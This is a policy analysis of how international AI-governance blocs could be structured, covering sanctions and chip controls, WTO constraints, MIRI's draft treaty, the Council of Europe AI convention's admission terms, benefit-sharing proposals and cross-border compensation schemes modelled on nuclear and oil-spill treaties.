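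Tracing AI through a supply chain is probably the plan's weakest point. A car designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar problem with far simpler goods. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. A bloc would do better to start with AI services and with products that contain a model, which officials can examine, and to focus more on chips.

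Leading AI states may also fear that certification will expose their companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues would reduce that risk by having national regulators, rather than international inspectors, examine the companies. But the organisation would need some knowledge of the latest methods to set good standards, and governments may refuse to share that knowledge. The organisation might then have to accept a recommended standard without the technical reasons for it. Smaller states could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them, which would lower C in the joining condition.

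### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member to discriminate between other members or to ban their goods. There are exceptions for measures needed to protect human life and for essential security interests. A separate agreement with similar exceptions covers services, and most companies buy AI as a service.

A dispute about shrimp shows what a bloc would have to do to use the exceptions. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found the ban discriminatory, because the United States had demanded essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and offered talks to the countries it had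 neglected. The revised measure survived a challenge in 2001.

An AI bloc would have a stronger case if it certified results instead of requiring other states to copy its statutes, and if it invited every affected state to negotiate. A clause like the Montreal exemption would also help. A ban on all non-members, even those with equally strict rules, would be much harder to defend as a safety measure.

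A legal challenge might not stop a bloc. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a state that loses before a first panel can often block a final ruling by appealing. Bloc members could use this to keep an unlawful import ban in place, and the states they target could use it to keep up unlawful retaliation. States that depend on trade and lack the power to retaliate have the most to lose when rulings can be blocked, and many of them are the smaller states that a bloc would want to attract.

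### An agreement among middle powers

The certification plan assumes that the leading AI states have started to regulate their own developers. A proposed agreement among middle powers instead assumes that the superpowers will race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at every cognitive task. No middle power can win such a race or stop it alone. Each could ally with a superpower and hope for good treatment if that superpower wins, but this would not protect it if the winner lost control of its system. Under the agreement, middle powers would act together to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building ASI.

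The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. This delay lets states show they are willing to act without exposing the first few to the anger of a superpower. The European Union and India would together roughly meet both conditions. The European Union and Japan would meet the GDP condition but have only about 7 per cent of the world's people, so a group of rich states would need to recruit at least one very populous country.

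Once in force, the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. Heavier penalties would apply to states that crossed red lines for research and development outside a shared verification system, with a set response for each line. As the research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. A superpower could avoid these penalties by submitting its projects to inspection. All members would take each step together, which would make the response predictable and spread any retaliation across the group.

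The proposal relies on each new member making it harder for other states to stay out, as in the invented example. If one superpower eventually joined, the other would face pressure from nearly the whole world. But the 20 per cent thresholds are a poor measure of control over AI. A middle-power bloc could meet both while having hardly any advanced developers or chips. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, came into force only when its parties accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited.

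Which countries join would matter more than how large they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all AI processors. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory these processors need. A bloc that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could seriously harm a non-member's AI programme by cutting off these supplies, but without those countries its main threat would be to stop buying the non-member's goods.

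The superpowers could retaliate. ASML's machines contain American components, many middle powers rely on American military protection, and the US order of June 2026 showed that Washington can cut foreign users off from leading models. China has comparable leverage. When it responded to American tariffs in April 2025 by restricting exports of seven rare-earth elements, carmakers around the world soon ran short of magnets. If members acted together under the agreement, a superpower would be unable to single one out for punishment, but it could still offer a private deal to the member suffering most.

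Time is an even greater difficulty. Export controls slow the arrival of new chips but leave existing data centres running. A superpower that expects to reach ASI in two years may accept huge temporary losses for a chance at a permanent advantage. In the invented example, the worried frontier power joins at a cost of 150. If the prospect of reaching ASI soon raised that cost to 160, it would join only once the bloc had 54 per cent of the market, but the other willing states have only 50. According to the proposal, even full economic isolation may fail at that stage, so middle powers have to act while the superpowers are still unsure that they can succeed.

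### A coalition led by the two superpowers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and other states would join over time.

The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Parties would also keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They could still use existing models and develop systems for specific purposes,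 such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

Article I denies non-parties the advanced chips and manufacturing equipment that parties may use under supervision, even if a non-party obeys every limit. A rule stricter than the Montreal Protocol's has some justification, because a government's own figures on its chip use would be worth little without inspections. But a non-party could accept inspections without joining. Exempting a state that did so and obeyed the limits would give up little safety, and it would make the rule easier to defend against the charge that it is a way for two superpowers to control everyone else's access to technology.

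Article VIII also puts pressure on non-parties by prohibiting parties from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise helping banned research. MIRI reads this as covering the parties' citizens and companies wherever the research takes place. Article X encourages but does not require parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party states. Parties have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but non-parties have made no such promise, so the coalition would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers to monitor them.

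Sanctions under this plan would be much stronger than any a middle-power agreement could impose, because most states with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. The plan's weakness is that the joining condition has to hold for each superpower before there is a coalition to threaten it with sanctions, so the motive to join must come from fear of ASI itself. In the July conference version of the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still acknowledged that the political will did not exist. President Trump's opposition to global regulation at the Shenzhen summit suggests that this had not changed by November.

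### Would non-members simply race ahead?

A common objection to a halt is that cautious states would give up their lead and reckless ones would overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up.

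MIRI adds several ways a non-party could do damage without building ASI itself. It could host research for a party that wanted to cheat, or attract some of the few people able to advance the field. Its companies could undercut those that had to pay for safety, which would give companies elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining. Monitoring it would also be expensive. That burden is heaviest in the early days, when there are many outsiders and few parties to monitor them, and it falls hardest on small countries.

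MIRI argues mainly that non-member states could not join an AI race without chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control every important stage of chip production, and MIRI considers it virtually impossible for anybody else to reproduce the whole chain. A non-member state would keep the chips it had already bought, but these would wear out and become obsolete. It could not secretly rent replacements, because member states would monitor how customers used their data centres. MIRI also proposes paying former AI researchers to move into safer work, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

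This is a good answer for the first few years, but it becomes less convincing as better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which the agreement monitors training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two years for the first training run and three days for the second.

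The research ban is supposed to prevent this. It would slow progress a great deal if the parties included nearly all the leading laboratories, whose technical staff Scher and colleagues put at about 5,000 people. But outsiders could continue their research, and MIRI concedes that their progress might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, although it expects this to take a state with little computing power many years. Chip denial therefore delays outsiders, but the length of the delay depends on how fast a small group can improve its methods without large experiments, which nobody has measured. This approach also assumes that China joins. If China stayed outside with its own chip industry, the same measures would slow a major competitor but could not stop it from competing.

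### When sanctions fail

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) accepts that some governments and companies will want ASI so badly that no threat can deter them. In the joining condition, their C is too large for any S. MIRI concludes that the coalition must make it impossible for them to build ASI, and compares the coalition to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. MIRI notes that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its GDP at the peak, but expects halting AI to be far cheaper.

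North Korea shows why MIRI does not rely on sanctions alone. After withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept building weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the case both as a failure of sanctions and as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. Under their draft, a party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face such action afterwards. A government might hesitate to join an agreement if leaving meant giving up its AI infrastructure.

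Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group, whether or not it is a party, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build ASI or is about to try. Except in an emergency, the parties must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may then sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The draft requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate, forbids annexation and regime change, and makes the attacker publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The middle-power proposal also claims a right of self-defence against the most dangerous projects.

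MIRI's *Summary* argues that a government that understood the danger might attack another country's ASI project even without a treaty, and presents the agreement as a way to avoid war. Known red lines could prevent some miscalculations. But a written right to strike also gives a nervous government a justification for attacking, and evidence about software is easy to misread, since a large data centre might be training a forbidden model or serving millions of ordinary users. The executive council would review each action, but its first members would be the two states most likely to have carried it out.

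The legal basis is weak as well. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many states reject any right to strike before an attack is imminent. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. States cannot create a wider exception by agreeing on it among themselves. In Article XII, the parties promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention that promise does not bind the state under attack or any ally outside the agreement. If either had nuclear weapons, a strike meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could lead to nuclear war. Chip controls and trade restrictions do not carry that risk, and a drafter who wants many states to sign has good reason to leave the use of force out of the text.

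## Terms on which non-member states can join or take part

Sanctions penalize states that stay outside a bloc, but a government deciding whether to join also weighs the obligations and benefits of membership. Both depend on the terms of admission, which also determine whether a state that wants to join can do so.

The main existing case is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Legal scholars regard the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The preamble refers to the need for a "globally applicable legal framework" (official text, Council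 of Europe, 2024), but in late 2026 most of the world's states could not yet join.

### Who may apply

From the start, the Council of Europe's convention on AI was open for signature by the Council's members, the European Union and eleven non-member states that had helped negotiate it: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Every other state, including China, India, Brazil and all African states, needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council's member governments. Under Article 31, the Committee can issue invitations only after the convention has entered into force.

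For the convention to enter into force, five signatories must ratify it, which means formally accepting it as binding, and at least three of them must be members of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories: 15 Council members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, at a ministerial session in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council, the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

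The delays add up. If all four had ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. An outside state that received an invitation at once and completed its accession on 15 April would become a party on 1 August.

Portfolio draws on the jurist Mujib Jimoh to explain why governments delay ratifying the convention. By signing, they gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI and take on only a duty not to defeat the convention's purpose. Ratification may need a vote in parliament and new laws. It would also start regular meetings of the parties to interpret the rules and monitor how states apply them. Governments may not want that scrutiny while their competitors avoid it. The EU could ratify first because its AI Act already meets most of the convention's requirements.

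Once the convention is in force, an outside state would normally ask to join through a letter from its foreign minister, according to a Council of Europe note (2025). The Council's staff consult all Council members, whether or not they have joined the convention, and any parties to the convention from outside the Council. A working group and then the Committee of Ministers examine the request. Every party to the convention must agree before an invitation goes out, and the invitation lapses after five years.

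Unanimity becomes harder to reach as a treaty gains parties. If each party had an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting to an applicant, five parties would admit it 90 per cent of the time, but 21 parties would do so only 65 per cent of the time. A party could also use its veto for reasons unrelated to AI, such as to punish a neighbour over a border dispute.

A coalition started by a few European states could instead admit, without a vote, any state that adopted its rules and passed an inspection. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is similarly open, since any state can join by depositing a document. A state with no frontier developer would know in advance what it had to do, and no single rival could keep it out. It would also share in the bargaining power of the European market when the coalition set conditions for foreign developers. But European states host few of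 the leading developers, so the coalition would at first have much more power over sales than over research. It would also be unable to choose its members, so it would have to rely on the inspection alone to screen them.

### What a state must accept first

A party to the Council of Europe convention must apply it to its own public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other work by companies, which includes most of what frontier developers do, Article 3 lets the state either apply the convention's main principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. The state must declare its choice by the time it ratifies or accedes.

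Overheid.nl lists only three declarations on this point. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the main principles and duties to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Norway will apply them too. Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can still make their choice when they ratify.

The convention forbids reservations, which are statements exempting a state from part of a treaty, except for one about federal systems of government. But the choice in Article 3 has part of the same effect, and a state may change its declaration at any time. The home state of a large developer could join and name a voluntary code of conduct as its appropriate measure. To challenge this, other parties would have to argue that the code fell short of the convention's purpose.

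Several exclusions make the convention even easier for a home state to join. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On these terms, the convention would do little to limit the risks of frontier AI.

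*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would require much more of a developer's home state. Developers could train a model above a set amount of computing power only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its management, and an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. A government that joined would have to let this network pause development at its own companies if the network found the risks unacceptable.

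The compute threshold determines which states have anything to regulate. Scholefield and colleagues review proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Only a handful of companies would need an audit at the highest threshold. A university in a small country could need one at the lowest, because sixteen H100 processors running at half their peak speed would finish a run of 10²¹ operations in about 17 hours.

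A state with no frontier developer would gain more than it gave up by joining a treaty with a high threshold. It would benefit from other states' restraint and from an independent check on the models its hospitals and ministries use, and it would have almost no companies of its own to restrain. It would probably still have to monitor its data centres, because a foreign developer could rent them. It might also lack the means to take part in oversight. Scholefield and colleagues name only seven jurisdictions with a safety institute or something similar, so members without one would need to share.

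Drafters also have to decide who must prove what before a project is paused. Britain's institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. Some researchers want developers to produce positive evidence of safety, while others want to design tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous. The first approach could stop a harmless project, and the second could let a dangerous one continue while officials argue over the results. A home state should know which rule applies before it joins, or it could leave over the first disputed test.

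Another way to make joining easier is to match duties to what a state can do. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends basing duties on a country's level of development, technical capacity and existing institutions. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and a Chinese researcher and a researcher based in Britain led the work. Under the proposal, leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, and affected parties would have a right to supervise them.

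A state with no frontier developer would have light duties and a claim to be heard. The World Internet Conference would add development funds for AI, long-term training and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building their capacity. It cites the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from the 1992 climate convention, but that convention sorted countries into fixed lists, and China stayed among the developing countries after it became the largest emitter. An AI agreement could avoid this by tying duties to facts that change, such as the computing power on a state's territory. A country would then take on more duties when a large data centre opened, without renegotiating its status.

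### What a state receives

Parties to the Council of Europe convention exchange information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they receive no money or technology. Article 25 also encourages parties to help non-parties follow the convention and to include them in exchanges of information, so an outsider may get some of the benefits without joining, though it would have no right to them.

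Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and could get help with civilian nuclear energy in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether rivals in AI could make a similar bargain, in which the leader would share some of its discoveries and the laggard would stop pursuing the most dangerous technology.

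In the model, two states do research over many periods, and in each period a state can share what it has learned. Each state builds up knowledge, but neither can predict when breakthroughs will come. A new technology may turn out to harm both. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss.

Stafford and Trager find that the two states can sometimes sustain such a bargain with nobody to enforce it, depending on the gap between them. When small, near-term advances are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are worth more and the stakes of winning are high, the states can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to compel the leader to make a deal. In other cases, the bargain can hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

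Paying the laggard to stop is less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. The laggard can take a single large payment and then resume the race. With regular payments, the leader will eventually be so far ahead that it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard can still threaten to return to the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word.

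As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader has 30 more units of knowledge than the laggard and adds 10 a year, and the laggard can credibly threaten to race only while the gap is below 40. If the laggard stops its research in return for cash, the gap reaches 40 after one year and the leader can stop paying. If the leader instead shares 8 of every 10 new units, the gap grows by only 2 a year and the threat remains credible for five years. The deal can last indefinitely only if the leader shares all its new knowledge, which it may never agree to do.

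In the model, neither side needs perfect monitoring. A leader could hide a discovery but would often have to forgo the profits from using it. Sharing also saves the laggard from repeating the leader's research and mistakes.

A state with no frontier developer has little to bargain with, because it cannot threaten to enter the race. The NPT nevertheless promised civilian nuclear help to states with no weapons programme, and an AI agreement could offer similar help with AI. Those states would depend on the treaty and on the leader's goodwill. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. Protection by nuclear-armed allies is part of the reason, so technology sharing does not fully explain this restraint.

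*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory that would give outsiders a share of what it produced. MAGIC would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations, and would make cloud-computing companies block them. They would also deny advanced chips to states that had not signed and to members that broke the rules.

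Any state could join MAGIC, though its laboratory would be closed. MAGIC would first work on narrow scientific systems, such as those for medical research, and all members could use its discoveries at little extra cost. If the laboratory later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the economic gains. Hausenloy and colleagues stress that states with no chance in the race could influence its direction, and that developing countries may suffer some of the worst harm from dangerous AI while having little power over foreign companies. For these states, this is the most generous of the proposals. It is also among the least likely to come about, because the leading states would have to close down their own companies' most valuable work. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside.

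Middle powers could form a club that pools money, chips, electricity and researchers to build advanced AI for its members. A state that could not afford a frontier laboratory alone would own part of one, and no foreign government could cut off its access. Poorer states might be unable to afford a share, so the club would need a cheaper class of membership or a way for them to contribute land, energy or data instead of money.

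The club would also add a developer to the race. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, a sixth would raise the yearly chance of a serious accident from 9.6 to 11.4 per cent. Even if the club's laboratory were half as risky as the others, the chance would rise to 10.5 per cent. The case for the club therefore rests mainly on independence and bargaining power. The club would reduce risk only if owning a laboratory helped its members win limits on other laboratories.

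### What say a state gets

The Council of Europe convention gives all its parties a seat in a Conference of the Parties, which can propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the rules. But the Committee of Ministers, in which parties from outside the Council have no vote, must approve any amendment before the parties can accept it. An approved amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so Japan, as a party, could block a change but could not get one approved without the Committee.

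Non-member states must also help fund the conference, each paying an amount it agrees with the Committee. If the Committee breaks off relations with a non-member state over grave violations of human rights or the rule of law, that state can lose its right to take part in the conference's work. A government may find it hard to explain to its parliament why it should pay for a body when others make the final decisions.

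Hausenloy and colleagues promise MAGIC's members influence but propose no voting rule, which is a serious gap in a plan for a world monopoly. A club that pools capability would face the same problem as soon as it set its first budget. Suppose three large states contribute 30, 30 and 20 per cent of the money and ten small states contribute 2 per cent each. If votes were proportional to contributions, the two largest states would together control every decision. If each state had one vote, the ten small states could spend the large states' money without their agreement.

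A double majority, requiring more than half of the states and more than half of the money, would avoid both results. The three large states would need the support of four small ones, and the small states together would need at least two of the large ones. States without developers would have influence if they could agree among themselves.

### Stages short of membership

Many states will want to take part without becoming full members. CERN, the European physics laboratory, offers one model. Its associate members, which include India, Pakistan and Brazil, pay a reduced contribution and have no vote on its governing council. Their scientists can apply for certain posts and their companies can compete for some contracts.

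An AI agreement could start by giving a state a place in the warning network in return for naming a contact and reporting its own incidents. A state that adopted the bloc's testing methods could then send observers to technical meetings. It would become a full member when it accepted inspections and binding limits. But if the early stages offer nearly everything, governments will stop there. It makes sense to give warnings to everyone and to reserve money, technology and votes for states that accept more duties.

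Secret research also needs its own terms of participation. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that including everyone may conflict with keeping dangerous methods secure. They propose broad participation in the ban on development outside the laboratory, but narrow participation in the laboratory's most advanced work. Selectors would consider researchers' expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and the fair representation of different countries. This is sensible, but a government whose scientists all failed the security checks would doubt that security was their only purpose.

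### Small and fast, or broad and slow

Supporters of a small group can point to the slow progress of the Council of Europe convention, which had one ratification more than two years after it opened for signature. Even the World Internet Conference, which wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, concedes that negotiations take years while AI systems change in months or weeks. Few states host frontier developers, so a handful of governments could address most of the danger at its source. Hausenloy and colleagues propose starting with bans in the United States and a few other countries, which would later grow into a treaty.

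The main objection is that founders write rules to suit themselves and latecomers have to accept them. The Chinese foreign ministry made a similar complaint about Pax Silica, rejecting exclusive groupings. The World Internet Conference, which does not speak for the Chinese government, criticises rules made by "small cliques". It argues that bloc arrangements deepen mistrust and close channels of information, making it harder to assess risks and respond to crises across borders. It also cites a United Nations count showing that, of 193 member states, only seven took part in all of seven major AI governance initiatives and 118 took part in none.

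China has an obvious interest in this argument, since such groups leave it out most often, but the argument is still partly right. A small group without China can act quickly, but its limits do not cover one of the two main sources of frontier AI. A universal negotiation would include China, but it would also give dozens of governments with no AI developers a chance to delay limits that hardly affect them.

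Whether a group should start small or open to almost everyone depends on what its members are sharing. Joint limits require the home states of the leading developers, including rivals, and few others at the start. Warnings and compensation should be open to almost everyone from the beginning, because warning another member takes little effort and anyone may become a victim. The founders of a small group can also promise to reopen its voting rules when membership doubles, which would give later members a chance to change terms they didn't help write.

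### How admission fails

Sharing benefits can also spread dangerous capability. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI methods are easier to copy than reactors. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that lets a smaller and better-understood system match a large one. If MAGIC, the international AI consortium they propose, released it, others could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful. They would therefore have MAGIC vet research before sharing it, even with members. Warning signs include requests for model weights or training methods when finished results would be enough, a sudden jump in the abilities of a member's own models, and chips that inspectors can no longer find.

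Members could share medicines and forecasts but keep the methods behind them secret. This is safer, but it weakens the bargain Stafford and Trager describe. A laggard that receives only finished products falls behind and can no longer threaten to resume the race. A bloc that shares only harmless benefits will therefore need another way to hold the leader to its promises, such as money the leader deposits in advance.

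A state may join an agreement only to weaken its rules. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the commission's ban on commercial whaling. In 2006, pro-whaling members won a 33 to 32 vote declaring the ban no longer necessary. The ban survived because changing it takes a three-quarters majority. In an AI agreement, signs of this would be a new member voting against every tighter limit, paying other states' fees in return for their votes, or weakening its declaration on private companies soon after joining.

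A high voting threshold for loosening limits protects against a member that wants to weaken the agreement, but the same threshold for tightening them makes it easier for that member to block stricter limits. Under the Council of Europe convention, one reluctant party can prevent any amendment from taking effect. An AI agreement needs a faster way to revise its technical limits as training methods improve. Members could let an expert panel lower the training threshold each year unless two-thirds of the members objected.

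States can take on duties under an agreement without gaining influence over its rules. Norway is outside the European Union but belongs to the European Economic Area, so it adopts most of the EU's single-market rules without a vote on them. It accepts this for access to the market, and it has experts who can follow the drafting in Brussels. A poor country that joined an AI bloc to keep its supply of chips might have neither a vote nor such experts. The World Internet Conference warns that developing countries often bear heavy compliance costs but have hardly any influence on decisions.

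This failure is easy to miss because such a state may comply for years without complaint. It sends no one to technical meetings, none of the adopted proposals come from it, and its officials learn of new standards after publication. Then it leaves when a rival group offers better terms. Paying for delegates and technical advisers would help, but a state also needs the power to influence decisions. The bloc could require support from a minimum number of members without developers before it adopts any rule that raises those members' costs.

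## Paying for harm that crosses the bloc's border

A scheme for compensating the victims of AI accidents has to specify whether victims in non-member states can claim and whether outside developers or their home states have to contribute. These decisions are separate, since a bloc might pay foreign victims entirely from its members' money, or charge a foreign developer and spend the proceeds only on its own people.

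Treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills have for decades dealt with compensation for victims outside the member states and obligations on outsiders. The nuclear treaties cover some victims in non-member states but require no payment from anyone outside. The oil treaties place duties on foreign ships but cover only damage in member states.

### A pool of $6 billion and losses of $10 billion

Suppose an AI accident causes $10 billion in losses, with $6 billion in member states and $4 billion elsewhere. The bloc has a $6 billion loss pool and may also be able to collect a $2 billion levy from the outside developer that caused the accident. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars.

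| Rule | Money available | Victims in member states receive | Victims elsewhere receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool pays only for losses in member states | 6 | 6.0 (100%) | 0 |
| Pool pays everyone at the same rate | 6 | 3.6 (60%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Pool and levy pay everyone at the same rate | 8 | 4.8 (80%) | 3.2 (80%) |
| Pool pays for losses in member states, levy pays for the rest | 8 | 6.0 (100%) | 2.0 (50%) |

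Including outsiders without charging a levy costs victims in member states $2.4 billion. The levy halves that cost but would have to reach $4 billion to pay everyone in full.

The last rule in the table is fairly generous to victims outside the member states, although it looks selfish. An ordinary insurer that had paid the victims in member states would take over their claims against the developer. If the pool did the same, it would hold 60 per cent of all the claims and collect $1.2 billion of the levy, leaving victims elsewhere with $0.8 billion, or 20 per cent of their losses. They would receive half of their losses only if the pool gave up its claim.

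The source of the money is a good guide to who should receive it. Members pay into the pool as insurance because they face a common uncertainty, so a state that paid nothing has little claim on their contributions. But a developer owes the same to everyone it harmed, whatever treaties their governments signed, because the harm has a common origin. The nuclear treaties divide their money in nearly this way.

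### Nuclear accidents

Sixteen states, nearly all of them European, are parties to the Paris Convention of 1960. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) gives the current text with an official commentary. Under the convention, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong, normally for at least €700 million, and must carry insurance or other financial security. If the insurance falls short, the state where the plant is located must pay the rest, up to that amount.

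Article 2 extends this cover to damage in three kinds of non-party state:

- a party to the Vienna Convention, a parallel nuclear treaty, if it and the operator's state have both joined the protocol that links the two treaties;
- a state that has no nuclear installation;
- any other state whose law gives equivalent benefits to victims in Paris states and follows the same principles.

The commentary justifies covering states without nuclear installations on the grounds that they "do not create any nuclear risks themselves" and that their people need protection from accidents elsewhere. This is the polluter-pays version of common origin. The victims' government does not have to sign or do anything else to qualify.

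The rule for states with reactors is a bargain. Each side exposes the other to danger and neither knows whose plant will fail, a situation close to common uncertainty, so each covers the other's people. Article 7 also lets states match amounts. If a reciprocal state would pay victims in Paris states only €300 million, a Paris state may reduce its own operators' liability for damage in that state to the same amount.

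Victims in a state that has reactors but no reciprocal law get no compensation unless the operator's state chooses to cover them. According to the commentary, this may encourage such states to adopt the Paris principles. The incentive is harsh because a farmer near the border loses compensation over a decision that only the government could make.

A bloc could apply the same test to AI. If $1 billion of the foreign losses in the example fell in a state that hosted frontier developers and refused reciprocal cover, the pool would exclude those losses and pay the other victims 67 per cent instead of 60. But a reactor is easier to identify than an AI developer. A country with one start-up that adapts foreign models should not lose its protection, so the test would need a threshold, such as the computing power that developers in the country use for training.

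Governments fund compensation above the first €700 million, and this money covers damage in fewer places. The Brussels Supplementary Convention, reprinted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005), adds up to €500 million from the state where the plant stands and then up to €300 million from all its parties together. Neither sum covers damage on the territory of a non-party state.

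The parties divide the last €300 million according to the thermal power of their reactors (65 per cent) and their GDP (35 per cent). A party with a tenth of the group's GDP and a fifth of its reactor power would pay 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 20, or 16.5 per cent, which is €49.5 million. With the same GDP and no reactors, it would pay €10.5 million. The reactor portion reflects common origin because it charges states according to the source of the danger. The GDP portion resembles an insurance premium, since even a state without reactors might need the cover. An AI version could replace reactor power with the computing power that each state's developers use for frontier training.

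The Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997 is open to states worldwide and puts even more weight on origin. The text in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) bases about 91 per cent of contributions to an international fund on reactor capacity, and the rest on the scale that the United Nations uses to divide its budget. States that have no reactors and are on the lowest UN rate pay nothing.

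Half of this fund is reserved for damage outside the state where the plant stands. The reserved half is meant to protect victims in one member state from another member that might look after its own people first. It is not a reserve for non-members, because Article V limits the fund largely to damage in states that are parties. Suppose the fund has 100 million, and two groups of victims, one at home and one in a neighbouring member state, each have 100 million in unpaid claims. If the unreserved half is split equally between the groups, each receives 25 million. The neighbours also receive all of the reserved half, so they recover 75 per cent of their claims and the victims at home recover 25 per cent.

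The same convention lets the state where the plant is located exclude damage in non-party states from the first layer of compensation, unless another nuclear treaty forbids it. Copying this text for AI would leave outsiders with no guaranteed claim, so the Paris Convention is the better model for a bloc that intends to protect them.

### Oil spills

When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner pays first. The 1992 liability convention makes the owner strictly liable, normally up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage, and requires insurance, according to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds, 2018). Their 1992 Fund pays victims who cannot get full compensation from the owner.

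The 1992 Fund collects money from anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year, according to IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). Each member state enforces payment under its own law. The Parliament of Grenada's *Oil Pollution Damage Compensation Fund International Convention Act* (2021), for example, allows a fine of up to 500,000 dollars for failing to contribute, and up to 2 million for a further offence. If nobody in a member state receives that much oil, nobody there has to contribute, but the fund still covers its coast.

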